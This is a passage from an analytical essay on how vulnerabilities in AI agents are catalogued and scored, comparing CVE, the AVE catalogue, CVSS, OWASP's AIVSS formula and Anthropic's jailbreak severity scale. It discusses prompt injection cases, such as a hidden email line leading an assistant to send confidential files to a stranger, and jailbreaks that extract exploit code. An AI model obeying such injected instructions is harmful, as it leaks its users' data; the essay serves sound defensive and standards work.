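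Adding a field for related CVE numbers to AVE records would solve much of the problem. The records have fields for codes from OWASP, NIST and ATLAS, but none for CVE or CWE, which AVE is supposed to complement. Bawbel could then send reports about a single product to the appropriate CNA and add the resulting CVE number to the record for the class. Someone whose scanner found the vulnerable version of Google's toolbox could look up a description of the attack, and a tester reading the description could find the products in which the attack had worked.

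## Whether severity scoring needs its own system

Each AVE record also has a severity score, and some people see severity as a reason for a separate catalogue. They claim that CVSS gives a prompt injection the same score whether the model can only chat or can also send mail and run code. They conclude that agents need a different score and a different catalogue to hold it. The AI security company Lakera supports the claim about CVSS, arguing that a flaw that looks moderate on paper can become catastrophic once an agent has tools and autonomy.

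The claim about CVSS is mostly wrong, at least for the current version. Even if it were right, a new scoring system wouldn't require a new catalogue.

### What CVSS already distinguishes

CVSS 4.0 has three metrics for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system, and three more for the same losses in "subsequent" systems, which are any others that the attacker can harm through the first. Version 3.1 had only one metric for whether the damage could spread. OWASP, which has written a scoring system for agents, tells analysts to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools, its delegated authority and its messages to other agents.

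Two of OWASP's own examples show that CVSS can distinguish attacks on agents that can act from attacks on agents that can only talk. In the first, which scores 9.4, an attacker injects instructions into a public agent that can run code and reach a company's internal development systems. In the second, which scores 2.1, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant that uses no external tools, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate answers. The second attack is also harder to carry out, which explains part of the gap. But the analyst also rated all six kinds of harm as high in the first case and none above low in the second.

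The same applies to the email assistant. If it can't send anything, the hidden line may spoil a summary, which is a small loss of integrity. If it can send confidential files to a stranger, the loss of confidentiality is high. The supplier has to guess what a typical customer keeps in those files, but CVSS's environmental metrics let a customer adjust the score for its own installation.

CVSS has limits when applied to agents. An analyst rates the complexity of an attack as either low or high, so a malicious email that works in 5% of tries could get the same rating as one that works in 95%. CVSS is also of little use for scoring most jailbreaks. Like CVE's definition of a vulnerability, it covers only harm to systems and what they hold, so a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon would get a base score of zero.

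### From a score to a catalogue

Neither limit means that agents need new identifiers, because a score can be attached to any identifier. CVSS itself is separate from CVE, and security teams have already added other ratings to CVE numbers when CVSS was not enough. Resilient Cyber describes two of these ratings. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to work out how urgently an organisation should respond, and CISA has adopted it in place of CVSS to set federal agencies' repair deadlines.

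According to the security company Spektion, OWASP's score for agents can also start from the CVSS score of a published CVE. Even AVE, the catalogue that seems to need a special score, was able to borrow OWASP's scoring method instead of inventing one.

A severity score that depends on what an agent is allowed to do is a poor match for a catalogue of attack classes. The same hidden line is harmless to one assistant and disastrous for another. Anyone scoring the whole class has to assume a typical agent, so the score is of little use to a customer whose agent is different. It makes more sense in a CVE record for one product, or in a company's internal ticket for one deployment.

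### How AIVSS works

OWASP's system is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The current version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It treats the CVSS 4.0 score as a starting point and adds an "uplift" for features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful. An analyst rates ten features as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full):

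| Factor | What earns a rating of 1 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent commits actions in production or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services or databases |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its plans and tools |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely, with weak guardrails |
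| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action |
| Persistence | It keeps long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | It can take on different roles or cross between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | It works with other agents in complex arrangements |
| Self-modification | It can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code |

The calculation then has two steps:

1. Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
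2. AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

The factors can therefore raise the CVSS score to as much as 10, but only the mitigation factor can lower it.

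### AVE's version of the formula

*Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* gives a different formula and attributes it to the same version of AIVSS:

AIVSS = ((CVSS score + sum of the factors) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

This takes an average where OWASP adds an uplift. With both multipliers set to 1, the results differ widely:

| CVSS score | Sum of factors | AVE's formula | OWASP's formula |
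|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 9.8 | 0 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

AVE's formula gives a score below the CVSS score whenever the factors add up to less than the CVSS score. The third row could be a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a server. Averaging lowers its rating from critical to medium because the server's software isn't very agentic, although the attacker can do just as much damage. A security team that used AVE's scores to rank its work would put this flaw behind many less serious ones.

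The last row uses the numbers in AVE's sample record, which AVE rates as high and OWASP's formula would rate as critical. Averaging also helps explain why AVE had no critical records in May 2026. To reach 9.0, the threshold for critical, the CVSS score and the factors must total at least 18 out of 20. Of the 45 scores AVE listed that month, four were high, 40 medium and one low.

AVE's list of factors also differs from OWASP's, with access to sensitive data and reliance on external code in place of context and opacity. Two scores labelled "AIVSS v0.8" may therefore measure different things, so comparing them requires checking the formula and factors behind each.

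### Ten factors that overlap

OWASP's formula avoids the problem with averaging, but it adds the ten ratings as if each contributed separately to the harm, when the effect of one can depend on another. Autonomy matters a great deal when an agent can send files and very little when it has no tools, but the formula adds the same amount to the score in both cases.

Suppose the email assistant has a CVSS score of 7.0 and factors that add up to 5, including 1 for autonomy. With both multipliers at 1, its AIVSS score is 8.5. If the supplier adds an approval step that reliably stops the theft, the autonomy rating drops to 0, but the score falls only to 8.2. An analyst could also count the approval step as a strong mitigation, which would lower the score to 5.5 but count the same repair twice.

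An agent's access to other systems can also count twice. It raises the CVSS score through the metrics for subsequent systems, and then raises the uplift through the factors for tools and multiple agents.

Other factors hardly vary between agents. In its ten worked examples, OWASP always rates opacity at 1 and never rates non-determinism at 0. These ratings raise every score without helping anyone decide which flaw to fix first. Non-determinism also raises the score even when the agent's variability makes a particular attack fail most of the time. OWASP says that assessing agents requires a shift from exploitability to probability, but the formula has no input for a measured success rate.

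The effect is clearest in the two examples that CVSS separated well. With OWASP's threat multiplier of 0.97, the agent that can run code rises from 9.4 to 9.9, while the assistant that only gives inaccurate answers rises from 2.1 to 7.1, which is high. The gap shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.8, even though the system was meant to show the difference between chatting and acting.

The 7.1 score also depends on a doubtful rating. OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because the attacker persuades it to update its own goal. But under the rubric, a 1 is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A rating of 0.5, which is for agents that can change only their own prompts or settings, would lower the score to 6.7 (medium).

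OWASP warns against reading too much into the decimals. It advises analysts to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent and not to average scores across findings. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, it sensibly recommends restricting what the agent can do before working on the underlying flaw. The ten ratings are more useful than the total for deciding what to restrict, because a company that sees the maximum rating for autonomy and tools knows what to change. The company could write the same ratings beside a CVE number without calculating a score.

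### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's proposal covers the jailbreaks that CVSS leaves out. It came out of the dispute over the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration. Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity.

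The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and cited CVSS as an example of an agreed standard. The proposal has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker models.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the technique works.
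- Ease of weaponization depends on how much human effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack. One that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique. One that is already online scores high.

A fuller draft followed within days, and SecurityBrief UK reported on it on 3 July. In this draft, Anthropic adds up the scores on the four criteria to place a jailbreak on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has no near-term remedy or becomes much more dangerous in combination with another.

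Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before any other tool did would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A CJS level therefore needs a date and a note of which tools the assessors used for comparison.

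The stop at zero is sensible, but above zero, adding the scores mixes urgency with potential damage. A technique can gain points by becoming public as well as by giving attackers more powerful abilities, so a well-known jailbreak of modest value might reach the same level as a secret one that helps experts. The first may need a quicker response, while the second may do more damage. CVSS separates urgency from damage more clearly by keeping evidence of exploitation in a different group of metrics from the base score.

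A common scale would still help the people who report jailbreaks. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describes AI companies that listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide on their own when to add new safeguards. With published criteria, a researcher could at least identify which score the company disputes.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, also proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble three of the four in Anthropic's draft, though this doesn't prove that the forum based its system on that draft.

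### A flaw in a deployment and a technique against a model

Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of AIVSS, objects that Anthropic's criteria leave out the deployment. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous against a model that controls production systems than against a customer-service chatbot. This is true, but including the deployment would make one score serve two purposes. AIVSS rates a flaw in a particular deployment for someone who can change that deployment's permissions, while the CJS scale rates a technique against a model for a developer deciding how quickly to change the model's safeguards.

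CVSS and the CJS scale can give opposite results. The hidden line in the email exposed a company's confidential files, so it deserves a high CVSS score as a flaw in the assistant. On the CJS scale it would probably be informational, or out of scope, because it gives the attacker no hacking ability that other tools lack. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write a working exploit for an unknown flaw could be CJS-4, while its CVSS score for the chatbot would be zero.

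AIVSS doesn't solve that second case. With a CVSS score of zero, factors that add up to 6.5 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, the formula gives 6.3. It would give the same score if the chatbot had written a rude poem, because the score is based on the agent and not on the jailbreak.

The case for a separate score is therefore strongest for jailbreaks. So is the case for an identifier outside CVE, since CVE excludes most jailbreaks and a CJS level has to be attached to something. But that need comes from CVE's definition of a vulnerability, and existing identifiers could meet it. The CERT Coordination Center and 0DIN already publish entries on jailbreaks, and either could add a CJS level for each model, with the assessment date. The date matters because a rival model released a month later might offer attackers the same help.

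## Who would assign the identifiers and who would use them

The CERT Coordination Center and 0DIN already have people who read reports and publish the results. A new catalogue would have to find people to do this work, including noticing when two researchers report the same attack under different names and ruling on reports that suppliers dispute. These people would need funding for years, since an identifier is only useful while people can still look it up. Even then, the identifiers would achieve little unless scanners, patching policies or regulators used them.

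### What already depends on CVE numbers

More than 530 organisations could assign CVE numbers by August 2026, up from 408 two years earlier, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Suppliers and security firms therefore bear most of the cost of judging reports, because they pay the staff who do it. A report about GitLab's assistant goes to people who can read GitLab's code, whereas Bawbel would have to assess it from outside the company.

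Other countries' databases also rely on CVE IDs. The European Union's vulnerability database is built around them, and Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told a conference that he didn't see the database as duplicating CVE. A CVE record for the email assistant would reach European users without anyone having to convert it to another identifier system.

Legal rules vary in how much they depend on CVE. In the United States, the strongest link is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists only flaws that have a CVE number. A 2021 directive ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines, and CISA has since issued another directive on how agencies should prioritise vulnerabilities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Its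 definition of a vulnerability, a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, doesn't mention CVE.

Suppose attackers were using the hidden line to steal files from real companies. CISA could not add the assistant's flaw to its catalogue without a CVE number, so the 2021 directive would set no deadline for fixing it. In Europe, a supplier covered by the Act might have to report the flaw whether or not it had any identifier. An AVE number would make no difference in either case. The argument that regulation ties everyone to CVE therefore holds for the American catalogue but not for the European reporting duty.

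### Record volumes in 2026

The main argument against expanding CVE's role is that the programme already has too much work. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives two much lower forecasts from early in the year, about 50,000 from FIRST and 70,135 from Jerry Gamblin.

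Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in vulnerability disclosures to people using AI to search for flaws. Exploitation has not kept pace. Google researchers counted 10,740 disclosures in August, more than double January's 5,045, but only 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Google*).

The people who run the CVE programme disagree about whether it can keep up. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability coordination, said in August that CVE "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a CVE Board member who works at Intel, said at another conference that week that she didn't think it could. Cerkovnik's team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVEs since January, which its representative Madison Ficorilli believed was a record for any CNA.

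Moving all behavioural attacks to another catalogue would hardly reduce CVE's load, because they are a very small part of it. At the 0.52% share that Maugeri found for adversarial AI flaws, 100,000 records would include about 520 of them. Even if each took ten times as much work as an ordinary record, perhaps because somebody had to repeat the attack many times, they would account for about 5% of the total effort.

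Reports about agents may still suffer from the rush. Ficorilli said that flawed reports written by AI had become so convincing, and took so long to check, that a maintainer might find it easier to accept one and make the fix. That works when the fix is adding a missing line of code, but it helps little with a report that an assistant obeys strangers one time in twenty, because the supplier then has to decide whether to retrain a model or remove a function that customers like.

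CISA is considering automating some of the sorting. At a CVE Program forum in July, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models used for this can misclassify findings, fail without clear warning or be manipulated (CVE Program). A prompt injection report could itself manipulate such a model, because it normally includes the text of an attack.

### What NIST stopped doing

In April 2026, NIST decided to add details only to priority records. This doesn't change how CNAs assign numbers, because NIST adds details after the numbers are assigned. In 2025, NIST added details to nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

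NIST also set aside its backlog of records from before March 2026 and stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when a CNA had already supplied one. Users can ask for an exception by email. NIST still prioritises flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, but a record for a little-known agent tool will often contain only what its CNA wrote.

CNAs vary in how much detail they add to CVE records. In early 2024, the CVE Program began encouraging them to include severity scores, CWE entries and product names, and about 20% of active CNAs started supplying scores and CWE entries, according to the CVE Foundation's *Improving CVE*. The foundation, which CVE Board members set up in 2025, points out that the programme has no built-in check on whether these details are right. Such a check could catch mistakes like the apparent confusion of CWE-1427 with CWE-427 in the two records.

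CISA published a paper on the quality of CVE data in September 2026. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA's paper did not address the problem of software identifiers. This omission matters for agents because EchoLeak's record still matches every version of Copilot, and more careful descriptions won't help a scanner until the identifiers can express something like "repaired on the server in May 2025".

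NIST asked the public in August how to modernise the NVD. In reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem. A new catalogue for agents would also need to hire reviewers while NIST and the CNAs were short of them.

### The July forum and the September rule change

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum on AI that finds software flaws, held on 30 July 2026. Most of the day was about the consequences: duplicate reports, false positives, exhausted volunteers and too few people to write fixes.

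According to the summary, some survey respondents wrote in free-text answers that adopting AI brought new risks, including prompt attacks, data leakage and immature AI libraries. None of the scheduled talks was about how to number prompt attacks. Participants supported more work on data standards and CVE's processes but reached no clear consensus on the scope of wider changes to the programme. The forum is not evidence that the CVE community had accepted or rejected identifiers for attacks on agents.

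Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, a company that makes vulnerability scanners, asked there for CVE information to show how flaws combine into an attack. That would still help with agents, because the email theft depended on both the model and the application, and one record showing this would be more useful than two unlinked records.

The CVE Board has since concentrated on a simpler matter, whether CNAs may put several vulnerabilities into one record. At least one CNA had begun doing this, citing rising volumes and efficiency (CVE Board). Board members objected that security tools need to identify each flaw separately. In September they decided to draft, and then vote on, a change from "should" to "must" in the rules on giving each vulnerability its own CVE number. They also wanted a formal procedure for CNAs that don't comply, which would start with notice and retraining and could end in removal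 from the programme (CVE Board).

This change would make it harder to record attack classes in CVE. A CNA that issued one record for the hidden line, covering all the assistants that follow it, would be doing roughly what the Board wants to forbid. The minutes also show that CVE's managers can discipline the organisations that issue its numbers. Any catalogue with more than one issuer will eventually need a similar power, or its users will have to guess what each issuer means by a single entry.

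### The 2025 contract scare

CISA is CVE's only sponsor, and its contract with MITRE to run the programme nearly expired in April 2025. Security teams around the world faced the prospect that nobody would be paid to run the system their scanners rely on. A year later, Cerkovnik said that contracts and funding were secure and that "Funding has never been an issue", but declined to give specifics. That may be true of CISA's budget, but it is not very reassuring to users, who would have lost the service just the same if a contract had lapsed for some other reason.

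The funding scare is the best argument for having some alternative to CVE. But it supports an alternative with safer funding, ideally from several sources, and has no bearing on whether agents need different identifiers from web servers. A small catalogue that depends on one company's income would be more fragile than CVE.

Besides its complaints about money, the CVE Foundation wants the programme to have a better way to handle disputed records and sort out duplicates after publication. It proposes a ticketing system in which anyone affected could see a case's status. Agents will produce many such disputes. For example, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether the design of MCP was a vulnerability, and customers who wanted to follow the argument had to piece it together from blog posts and quoted emails.

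Lisa Olson of Microsoft, a member of the CVE Board, said in August that most regulators still think CVE should remain the standard. She added that the programme would have to "rise to the moment" to keep a competitor from replacing it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as CNAs

In the summer of 2026, the CVE Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status as researchers, so that they could assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software. This does not settle who should assign identifiers to attacks on agents, although the two companies know their own models better than anyone else.

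The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six months, after which the programme may extend, change or end the arrangement. A participating company must have a human validate each finding and provide reproducible evidence. It may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a CNA. If the supplier isn't one, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA, and may publish its own record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

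The terms are less clear about the companies' own products. One sentence says that the pilot should focus research on "frontier labs' products and applications" in significant use, which could include ChatGPT or Claude. But nearly all the detailed requirements are about other people's software, and none mentions prompt injection or jailbreaks. The Board's August minutes confirm that the pilot does not change the CNA rules, so OpenAI gains no new grounds for accepting or refusing a report about an agent.

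Some of the pilot's advice would improve records for agents. It includes questions that a company might put to its model when drafting a record, such as whether customers could add other controls and whether the real problem is a function that should not have been on by default. For the email assistant, that default probably is the real problem. Saying so in the record would help administrators more than a sentence about improper neutralisation, because they would know to turn off external sending.

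If the programme later made AI companies responsible for assigning identifiers to flaws in their own agents, they would be judging their own products. This is already normal in CVE, where Microsoft published the record for EchoLeak. Suppliers generally have the best evidence about a flaw, but they also have a reason to play it down. The conflict of interest may be worse for agents because outsiders can't inspect a hosted model or repeat a test on a version that has since been replaced. A researcher whose report the supplier rejects would need somewhere else to submit it.

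### Security firms and the Cloud Security Alliance

Specialist firms could provide that second opinion for agents that few people use, but the largest suppliers assess their own. HiddenLayer (2023) has been a CNA since December 2023, and its scope covers its own products and any third-party software outside another CNA's scope. It can assign an identifier to a flaw in an agent from a small supplier that has never dealt with CVE. It can't do the same for Copilot, because Microsoft is a CNA.

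Companies that the press calls AI security firms may do quite different work. HiddenLayer studies attacks on AI. AISLE uses AI to find flaws in ordinary software, which doesn't necessarily qualify it to say when a model's behaviour is a vulnerability. AISLE became a CNA for its own products on 22 July 2026, and by 26 August its scope also included third-party software that no other CNA covers, according to ThreatCluster's *AISLE Expands CVE Numbering Authority Scope Under ENISA* (2026).

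The Cloud Security Alliance, which proposed the CWE-AGNT entries, is the organisation most often expected to become a CNA for agents. It is already a CNA, but its scope does not yet cover agents. *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) announced the authorisation in April and gave the initial scope as vulnerabilities in the Alliance's own software tools. The Alliance was organising research with existing CNAs towards coordinating reports about agents.

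AISLE's scope widened within weeks. If the Alliance's did too, it would still cover less than "a CNA for agents" suggests. Under the present rules, Microsoft and GitLab would keep assigning identifiers for their own products, and the Alliance would mainly handle open-source tools and small MCP servers whose developers have no CNA. This would still be useful, because several of the records that cite CWE-1427 concern small projects of this kind, and the choice of CWE entry has been least consistent for them. The Alliance could assign CVE identifiers to these flaws by one standard and link them to a shared description of each attack, without creating a new series of numbers.

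### GCVE

GCVE, whose database reproduces many of the records discussed earlier, is a system for issuing new identifiers that also keeps existing CVE numbers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, started it in 2025. Approved organisations, called GCVE Numbering Authorities, issue identifiers under their own policies, and each identifier contains the issuing authority's number. Zero is reserved for CVE, so EchoLeak is both CVE-2025-32711 and GCVE-0-2025-32711.

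An organisation that specialised in agents could join GCVE and publish a record for the hidden line as an attack class. It wouldn't need to persuade a CNA that the class was a vulnerability, and software that reads GCVE could show the record next to the CVE records for individual assistants. But ten authorities could each publish their own record of the same attack. GCVE makes it easy to see who issued a number, but a tester would still have to work out which of the ten records described something new.

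GCVE also makes it easy to add fields. GCVE (2026) defines an optional extension for recording whether AI helped to write a record, which model it was and how thoroughly a human reviewed the result. This extension doesn't cover attacks on AI, but a similar one would suit them. It could hold the model tested, the test date and the number of attempts and successes, and software that didn't recognise these fields could discard them. The existing extension can also name the authority behind each claim, which would help when a researcher measures a success rate of 5% and the supplier reports 1%.

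CIRCL founded GCVE but also takes part in CVE. In May 2026, it announced (CIRCL, 2026) that it had become a CNA under ENISA, which has recruited and trained European CNAs as one of the programme's "Roots" since November 2025. CIRCL expected this to reduce ambiguity in how people refer to vulnerabilities. Its decision suggests that even the founders of an alternative need CVE numbers to reach the people who fix vulnerabilities.

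### Bawbel's promise

Bawbel alone controls AVE's records and format, which has some advantages for a young catalogue. A single editor can keep records consistent and fix a mistake in an afternoon, while CVE's working group spent more than a year on its AI playbook.

Bawbel says it wants a neutral body to take over AVE eventually, with no organisation holding a majority. It names OWASP, the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation as possible homes and promises not to use its control for commercial advantage. Bawbel will transfer ownership when AVE reaches "the adoption level where neutral governance makes sense", but it gives no figure for that level and would itself decide when AVE had reached it.

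Neutral governance is waiting for adoption, but adoption may have to wait for neutral governance, because a rival scanner company has little reason to adopt numbers that a competitor controls. Bawbel could resolve this by committing to a date for neutral governance, or by giving two or three outside organisations a vote on new records now. The specification already invites organisations interested in sharing control to get in touch.

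AVE's open licence offers partial protection if Bawbel loses interest or closes, because anyone could copy the existing records and keep them online. But if two groups each continued the catalogue, both would issue the next number, and AVE-2026-00049 might then mean two different attacks. Users need one recognised successor, which a licence can't provide.

Another gap is that the specification describes no way to appeal a dispute to anyone outside the company. Suppose a supplier that sells a scanner competing with Bawbel's objected to being listed in a record as an affected platform. Even if Bawbel handled the complaint fairly, it might have trouble convincing the supplier of that.

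### Earlier catalogues outside CVE

Other groups have started catalogues because CVE didn't cover something they cared about. None of them dealt with AI agents, but they had the same difficulty persuading people to use a second set of names.

Common Malware Enumeration is the closest parallel, because it named what attackers made rather than developers' mistakes. MITRE launched it in 2005 because antivirus companies were giving the same virus different names during large outbreaks. MITRE stopped issuing identifiers within about two years. Attackers had moved from a few famous outbreaks to many smaller, targeted ones, so the public had less need for common names, and MITRE turned to a standard language for describing how malware behaves. AVE's broad classes should stay useful longer than names for single viruses, because one record is meant to cover every variant. Even so, the earlier scheme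 had MITRE's backing and addressed a real problem, and it still ended after attackers changed their habits.

The Smart Contract Weakness Classification registry covered programs that run on blockchains such as Ethereum. It had 37 entries, most of them linked to a related CWE entry, and auditors found them useful because each included sample code. Its maintainers have not thoroughly updated it since 2020, and its website now has a warning about errors and omissions and a referral to newer guidance. People still cite the old entry numbers, which shows that an abandoned catalogue can remain in use for years after it stops being reliable. Anyone who builds AVE numbers into a scanner today faces the same risk.

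In 2021 the Cloud Security Alliance started the Global Security Database, which was meant to be more open than CVE and to cover more kinds of problem, but it didn't displace CVE. Five years later the Alliance decided to become a CNA, which suggests that it now expects to achieve more from inside the CVE programme.

The open cloud vulnerability database had a clearer gap to fill when researchers at the cloud security company Wiz helped launch it in 2022, because flaws in hosted services rarely received CVE numbers then. It listed these flaws by name and described what customers should do. CVE now accepts such flaws too, so the database is no longer the only place to find them, though it can still explain them better than a short CVE record does.

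Flaws in particular agent products could follow the same path as cloud flaws, and CVE has already begun to cover them. But the CVE Program has shown no interest in cataloguing classes of attack, so the obvious competitor to a separate catalogue of those is MITRE's ATLAS.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the first American bill on the subject, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, in May 2024. The bill would have directed NIST to update the NVD, and CISA either to update the CVE Program or to develop a new process for tracking voluntary reports of AI vulnerabilities. It would also have created a public database of AI security and safety incidents, which could have held many of the jailbreaks that CVE excludes. Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended in January 2025.

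The White House came closer to stating a preference in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies that run critical infrastructure would exchange warnings, and encouraged them to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels where suitable. These recommendations concern sharing and don't require anyone to give an attack a CVE number.

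Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) uses the plan to argue for building on CVE, because tools and companies already use it and would adopt new standards faster if they were part of it. The company also thinks CVE needs to expand, since it has traditionally excluded harmful components such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. This somewhat overstates the gap, because a legitimate model that someone has backdoored can already have a CVE record. The company also worries about attacks that gradually corrupt a system's reasoning without breaking any particular product, and most of those are still outside CVE.

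The US government's latest initiative is Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would help the office worker's employer only if there were a patch, or at least a setting to change. Somebody would still have to tell the employer to stop the email assistant from sending files to strangers, whichever identifier the clearinghouse used for it.
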